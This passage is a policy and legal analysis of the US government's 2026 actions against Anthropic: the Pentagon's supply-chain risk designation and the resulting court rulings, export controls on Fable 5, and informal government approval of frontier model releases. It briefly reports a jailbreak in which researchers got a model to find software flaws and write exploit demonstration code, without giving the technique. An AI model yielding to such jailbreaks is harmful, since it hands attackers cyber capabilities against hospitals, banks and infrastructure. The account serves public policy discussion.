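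Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use. Once the Department had installed a model, the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down.

In September 2025 the Department first insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's account. The company agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language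 into every Department contract for AI services. This made it harder to grant Anthropic an exception, because Hegseth would have had to depart from his own published policy.

Amodei meanwhile argued his position in a long essay and a newspaper interview. The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the limits.
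- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **2 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo setting out the government's reasons.
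- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic received notice of it the next day.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.
- **5 March:** The Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The appeals court dates this order to 6 March.)

Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the formal paperwork was ready. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on the day of the president's post, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders the following week.

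### Why the case went to two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain federal work. Hegseth relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic, and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to a specific court. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how this split the legal challenges.

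| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement security law |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| A main safeguard | The secretary must find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | The firm gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
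| Where the firm can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March and had to win both to get back into Pentagon work. A government that can cite two overlapping statutes therefore has a considerable advantage over a firm, even if officials obey every ruling.

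### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is being decided. It stopped agencies from carrying out the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent the Department from lawfully changing suppliers.

Her final ruling in August reached the same result on nearly every claim. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the officials' actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in the officials' words. Hegseth had condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

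The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused the contract term quietly. Its strongest argument was that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and the dispute began only when he refused the term. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, but accepting the term on 27 February would not have resolved that concern.

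She also found that the Department had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, which mattered because the memo contained a basic technical mistake. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government stopped making the claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might sabotage the next version. But the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and the Department decides whether to install it.

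The section 3252 designation also failed under the statute itself. Lin read the statute as addressing covert sabotage by adversaries, which is quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of one. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

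The government's other dealings with Anthropic made the security claim look even weaker. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence a few days before he called it a danger. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

The government won one important point, because Anthropic had not shown that the president lacks the constitutional power to order every agency to stop using a product. Lin also distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case from this one. The challengers in that case had failed to prove retaliation because the president's order contained no hostile language and had a real security basis. Anthropic's case would probably have been much harder to win if the government had given the same orders in neutral language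 after a few weeks of paperwork.

### Whether the government obeyed

The administration largely complied with the March injunction. It removed the risk labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to a court filing described in AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August Lin refused to delay the permanent injunction by even a week because, she noted, the government had already complied for more than five months.

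The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After the final ruling the government signalled another appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

The Next Web also reports that in March the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood regardless of the injunction. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts without violating the injunction, because the section 4713 designation was still in force and Lin had no power over it. It was less cooperative about Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order, but at the March hearing they refused to agree to an injunction against it,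 and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it by August.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control of military AI purchases during an active conflict. The judges promised a quick decision instead and ruled in late September, more than six months after Anthropic had filed.

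Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both worked in the first Trump administration before President Trump appointed them to the court. *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* points out that a Republican president also appointed Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, so partisanship alone doesn't explain how the judges voted.

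Katsas's main argument was that "manipulate" has its neutral dictionary sense of skilfully controlling something, so a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest summary of this argument. The court did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

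This reading also answered a point that had badly hurt the government's case in San Francisco, that Anthropic has no remote switch for turning off an installed model. Anthropic still shapes the behaviour of each new version in training, and the Department can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. He also accepted that the secretary could make a clean break, because checking every use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow and uncertain.

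Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is constitutionally protected speech, but held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because the Department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth declined to change his mind on 3 June.

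Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. Congress had listed "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested that the word meant deceptive, subversive acts. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

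### How far the two rulings conflict

The two courts' rulings on the statutes can both be right. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, whose definition is narrower. The courts disagree more sharply on speech, since Lin found retaliation in statements by the same secretary about the same dispute. Part of the difference is that she was judging all the government's measures against Anthropic together. A refused contract term can plausibly explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using it.

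The D.C. Circuit's reasoning on notice is harder to accept. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, so a later hearing before him was unlikely to change it. Five weeks earlier, the same court had found that the Pentagon should have given notice before labelling another firm, Hesai, a Chinese military company, although it left that label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

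The broad reading of "manipulate" could in principle cover every frontier developer, because they all shape their models' behaviour in training. A secretary would still have to identify a national security risk, but judges defer heavily to the executive on that question. CCIA therefore regards the decision as a threat to ordinary licensing terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and had ignored the Department's own words about ideology. It also argued that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that Congress's statements about the law's purpose contradict the dictionary reading.

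The full court may well agree to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation stays in force in the meantime.

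### What a military may ask of its suppliers

Apart from Hegseth's insults, the Pentagon has a practical argument and a democratic one. The practical argument is that commanders have to know their tools will work, and they cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object to it. The democratic argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, while nobody elected Amodei. If his company can forbid something that the law allows, a private executive has overruled the people's representatives on a question of life and death. Another supplier could use the same power to forbid something that supporters of Anthropic's two limits might want, such as helping to defend an ally that the supplier's owners dislike.

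The Pentagon also pointed to specific incidents. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Still, an officer who had just relied on Claude in a raid would understandably find the executive's question alarming.

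Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, states the principle well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The less an executive respects legal limits, the less a promise of "lawful use" protects anyone. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If officials obey the law and the law is adequate, the company's limits add little. But the executive's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

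Even at their strongest, the Pentagon's arguments justify only a decision not to buy Claude, which nobody disputed it had the right to make. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts what the Department did with winding down the relationship. The Department reasonably answered that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so ending its own agreement would not have removed the model. Lin replied that ordinary rules for banning suppliers also cover subcontractors. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include some versions of Claude, so the government's point has some force.

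That argument would justify a narrow exclusion from military systems, but not banning Claude from civilian agencies or telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Those measures did nothing to make military software more reliable and were useful mainly for making an example of the company.

### What resistance cost, and what rivals accepted

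Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the feared loss would come from customers afraid of being associated with the company.

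These were forecasts by a company seeking an injunction, and they described what would happen without one. Reuters reported that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, but no court has tested that figure. The government's lawyers pointed to the growth in the company's revenue and valuation in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. Still, by September the company was heading for what Reuters called a "highly anticipated" initial public offering, so the dispute had evidently not deterred investors.

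The surviving designation discourages customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may well drop them even where the designation doesn't apply, since keeping Claude in one division and out of another takes work and could lead to mistakes.

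OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo, though he had an obvious interest in criticizing it. Hegseth had already told him that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the January instruction requires all their contracts to include "any lawful use" language. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities.

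### The four questions

The contract term depended on the Department complying with it, unobserved, for as long as it used Claude. It was a weak safeguard even before the dispute, because Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a news report.

When the Department no longer wanted the limits, officials went beyond ending purchases and used procurement and national security powers against Anthropic. Most of the agencies involved had no part in the dispute. In the terms used earlier for executive conduct, Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit saw a lawful use of discretion in the narrower action it reviewed.

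Other institutions could protect Anthropic but not its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Lin's injunction left the company free to sell to civilian agencies and blocked the boycott by contractors. The letters that six congressional committees received about the designation lacked the explanation the law requires, and Congress did not ask for more. No court ordered the Pentagon to keep the limits, and none could have ordered it to keep buying Claude on Anthropic's terms. The people the surveillance limit was meant to protect were not parties to the contract and had no say in whether the limit survived.

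Anthropic lost its largest defence customer, and perhaps much more, by resisting, but it could afford to lose that revenue and to fight in two courts at once. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts would have had good reason to give in, as some large law firms did when the same administration targeted them.

The contract term kept Anthropic from agreeing to either use, and the company's refusal made public a demand that officials might otherwise have settled in private. The term did not stop the military from doing the same things with another company's model. The courts have so far protected most of Anthropic's business, but even if the company wins its rehearing, the Pentagon can decline to renew the contract and buy from a supplier that accepts any lawful use. A limit that covered every supplier would have to come from Congress, and it would work only if the Pentagon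 obeyed it.

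## Government approval of frontier model releases

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the government would buy. In the summer of 2026, other officials in the same administration gained influence over whether developers could release new models to anyone. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each kept a new model from the public until officials agreed to its release. No statute required this approval, so critics call the practice de facto licensing.

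### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies sixty days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Models above a certain level of hacking ability become "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

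Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

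Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces that clause to a dispute among the president's allies. A draft had given the government 90 days of access. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. They argued publicly that a review would slow American developers in the race with China. There was also a legal concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

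The clause gives less protection than it seems to, because it stops officials from citing section 3 as a source of licensing power but does not forbid them to use another law for the same purpose. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The review is also only partly voluntary, since, as Tillipman points out, the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer has not asked.

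Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had already completed more than 40 model assessments under publicly announced agreements with developers. The order moved the most important judgement from CAISI to an intelligence agency, which applies a secret threshold.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

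On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence.

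The concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export controls were a reluctant last resort against something close to a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but inventing it would have been risky because other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

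Some observers suspected retaliation. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from a false alarm, and two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials probably acted more from real concern than from a grudge, though a grudge might help explain why they chose such a blunt measure. They also decided quickly and with little consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, later told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

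Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with working with the government to address the risks. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

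By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and significant computing power for government research. A company trying to get its newest product back on sale is in a poor position to refuse requests, though there is no public evidence that officials demanded these commitments, and some of them continued existing cooperation. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

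### How approval became routine

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said it was at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites these events as its main evidence that government approval had become a practice. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026), written for business clients, also describes federal vetting of GPT-5.6's first users.

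OpenAI agreed to wait without being ordered to, because it had just seen its main rival lose a product overnight. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarizes a CNBC report that the government would now have to approve which partners get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources. A White House official said that the government does not approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate, because approving a model's first users is not formally the same as approving its release. Sacks also objected, warning that this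 was how to "lose the AI race".

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

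The government's scheme had by then acquired a rough equivalent for most parts of a licensing law:

| Part of a licensing law | What the government used instead |
|---|---|
| A published standard | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| An application | Early government access to the model, formally voluntary |
| A formal decision | Informal clearance, with no published deadline |
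| A penalty for going without a licence | The example of Fable, and the risk of losing federal contracts |
| An appeal | None under the executive order |

The scheme's advantage was speed. OpenAI waited twelve days for clearance and Anthropic waited eighteen, and both models reached the public. Klubrádió, by comparison, waited years for a ruling. A developer in favour with the administration might reasonably prefer a phone call to a long application, but the arrangement works much less well for a developer whom officials ignore.

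On 29 September the president announced a new approach, at least in tone, when he signed an accord at the White House with the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The president called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility that the steps could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

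The president also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He issued an executive order the same day. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

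The accord's reported terms do not mention government approval of releases, so it apparently left the June order and the secret framework in place. Its audits depend very little on officials, which would be a strength if anyone else could enforce them. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce the accord because the obligation is only moral.

### Why courts could do little

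The Commerce letter relied on an unusual power, which lets the department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

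Lawyers doubted that the letter was lawful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export only if the technology is actually released to that person. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a stretch to call this a release. Commerce could respond that rivals copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Commerce had also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, to justify cutting off users from every country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought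 existing law did not cover it.

In most fields a company could make these arguments in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. But Congress exempted nearly all decisions under the export-control law from the Act's judicial review and its requirements for public notice and comment, in a provision of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code.

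Companies can still challenge acts that are ultra vires, meaning beyond an agency's legal powers, but only on narrow grounds. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges over 53 shipments and then disputed Commerce's view that it could be liable without knowing about a violation. The D.C. Circuit held that an ordinary legal error is not enough and that a challenger must show the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand". The judges compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

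Eleven days later Judge Katsas, who would rule against Anthropic in 2026, applied the same test to a Chinese textile company's claim in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). He added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security, and he doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be ultra vires. That doubt would have seriously weakened a challenge to the Fable order, because the best arguments against the order concern what counts as a release and rest largely on Commerce's regulations.

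Companies can still bring constitutional claims. FedEx also argued that Commerce had denied it due process, and a trial judge considered that claim before rejecting it. Anthropic could have alleged retaliation, as it did against the Pentagon, but Commerce could have cited a specific technical report in response.

No court ruled on the Fable order. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued to cancel it on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A restriction that lasts less than three weeks can therefore achieve its purpose and end before any judge examines it.

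Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the June order creates no right enforceable in court. A developer therefore has no remedy under the order if the NSA director mislabels a model or officials keep it for 60 days instead of 30. An essay in Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. That may be true of a formal system, but officials never created one. They sent one company a letter and asked another to wait.

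### How buying power turns a request into a condition

The government can also reward developers for cooperating. Tillipman, who studies procurement law, describes three ways a voluntary review could become a condition of selling to the government.

Congress can change the private market by setting rules for what federal agencies buy. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers made all their products accessible because that was cheaper than maintaining a separate government version.

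The president can set policy by issuing an order, which the budget office and the agencies then turn into contract terms. After an order against "woke AI", the Energy Department told its contracting officers to insert a clause that binds subcontractors at every level, and warned that breaking it could end a contract. Security checks for cloud computing began as guidance, but suppliers had to pass them in practice before Congress wrote them into law.

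When awarding an individual contract, a contracting officer can give a bidder extra credit for having submitted its model to the government's review. Because the decision applies only to that contract, there is no general rule to challenge, and a developer that wants the work will submit its model before anyone makes review compulsory.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June added the threat of losing government contracts. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tillipman reports that it also directs them to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with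 its AI policies, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. A developer could therefore lose defence business even if it sells only through another firm's products.

Tillipman mainly forecasts from earlier programmes and cites no tender that already rewards participation. The government also has good reasons to want tested models, since an ordinary purchasing office cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, and central testing would save each agency from having to try. She worries about the secrecy, because a losing bidder can contest the published terms of a tender but probably not the classified benchmark behind them.

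### The case for a power to halt a release

The government's underlying concern is serious. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone removes the safeguards on such a model, hospitals and banks could be harmed before their staff can repair their systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the controls but accept that a failure of the guardrails could give an attacker real advantages against fragile infrastructure. Officials who learn of a serious jailbreak have to act before Congress can hold hearings.

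Many critics of the June order therefore want the government to have some power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also suggests that Congress may need to authorize temporary restrictions, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

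Others object to the government having this power at all. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all software has flaws that need repair, and asks whether the government may now switch off an American AI product whenever somebody finds one. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that sudden shutdowns discourage foreign customers from depending on American models. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have built that model long before the letter, so the order can explain at most how it was advertised. They also argue that the ban shut most engineers at American labs out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover. Their broader point about trust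 is stronger, because any business that had built a service on Fable lost access to the model without warning.

### Safeguards against an executive that ignores them

Most proposals would allow some emergency power but try to limit it. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills before Congress in the summer of 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, proposes separating the body that tests models from the authority that acts on its findings. The government would have to issue a written decision and prove its case, and any restriction would have to be proportionate, short and open to court review. Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common testing method, with classified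 details in an annex, and let accredited outside laboratories use it.

Publishing the approval criteria lets other people repeat the test, and a judge can then find an error without ruling on motive, as in Klubrádió's case. An official can still ignore a published criterion as easily as a vague one. The criteria should measure how much danger a model adds to what is already available. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on this basis. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the flaw in Fable would have scored low, and any laboratory with access to the other models could have checked that score.

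A time limit on a restriction works only if the restriction lapses automatically when the time runs out, so that the developer can release the model without official approval. If an official has to lift the restriction, that official can keep it in place by doing nothing. Even with automatic expiry, a government could immediately issue a new order on slightly different grounds, so the law would also have to forbid repeat orders without new evidence.

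Disclosure depends on officials who may have something to hide. The Pentagon's letters to Congress about Anthropic, for example, were incomplete. A legal right for developers to publish any order they receive would be more reliable. Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived, and OpenAI was open about the government's request. But both companies did so voluntarily, and another firm might keep quiet in the hope of a better deal.

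Court review is stronger here than in a contract dispute because a developer can switch its model back on without officials' help once a judge cancels a ban, whereas a restored contract still depends on officials to place the orders and pay the bills. Prosecutors who wanted to punish the developer would have to convince a court. For this review to work, Congress would need to remove the export-control exemption for AI models and require a quick interim ruling. Even the expedited Anthropic case in the D.C. Circuit took more than six months. If courts treat models or their output as protected speech, the First Amendment may also require clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Officials who lost could still retaliate through contracts, which a ruling about one model would not prevent.

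A congressional override is the weakest of these protections. The president can veto a resolution that lifts a restriction, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to succeed. A better rule would end every restriction after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it. The president would then need Congress's help to keep a model off the market for longer. But if Congress deadlocked, a dangerous model could be released.

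All these protections fail if officials can choose a different law. If Congress creates a careful emergency power over AI models but leaves export controls as they are, an official who wants to avoid scrutiny would send another export letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the protections to apply whatever authority the government uses. That is probably the most important provision to look for in the Frontier Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or any later bill. But a statute can't easily control a phone call asking a company to wait. OpenAI agreed to such a request, so there was no order for a judge to cancel.

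### Two models under two licences

A hypothetical case shows how much the design of a licence matters. Two developers finish new models in the same week. One developer, a donor to the president's party, has a model that breaks into a water utility's control software in 40 of 100 trials. The other, a company that has criticized the president, has a model that succeeds in two of 100, no more often than models already on sale.

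Under a discretionary licence, officials may approve any model whose release they consider "consistent with national security", and they have no deadline. Under a licence with published tests, an accredited laboratory runs the trials, and a model passes if it succeeds no more than ten times. The tasks stay secret so that developers cannot train for them, but the scoring rule is public. A model that passes gets automatic approval after 30 days unless officials publish a reasoned objection, and one that fails stays off the market unless they publish reasons for an exception.

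| Licence and model | Officials who follow the law | Officials who reward friends and punish critics |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, dangerous model | They block it | They approve it and cite the developer's promises |
| Discretionary, harmless model | They approve it | They leave the application pending |
| Published tests, dangerous model | They block it | They invent an exception, or ignore an illegal release |
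| Published tests, harmless model | Approval comes by day 30 | Approval comes on day 30, or they publish an objection that a court can check |

Under a discretionary licence, a company that has criticised the government has very little to challenge in court, because officials can delay approval without refusing it. They can say they are still studying the model while the company loses customers every week. With published tests, officials have to explain in writing why a model is too dangerous if it succeeded only twice on a test where the limit is ten successes. A judge can assess that explanation without knowing much about AI.

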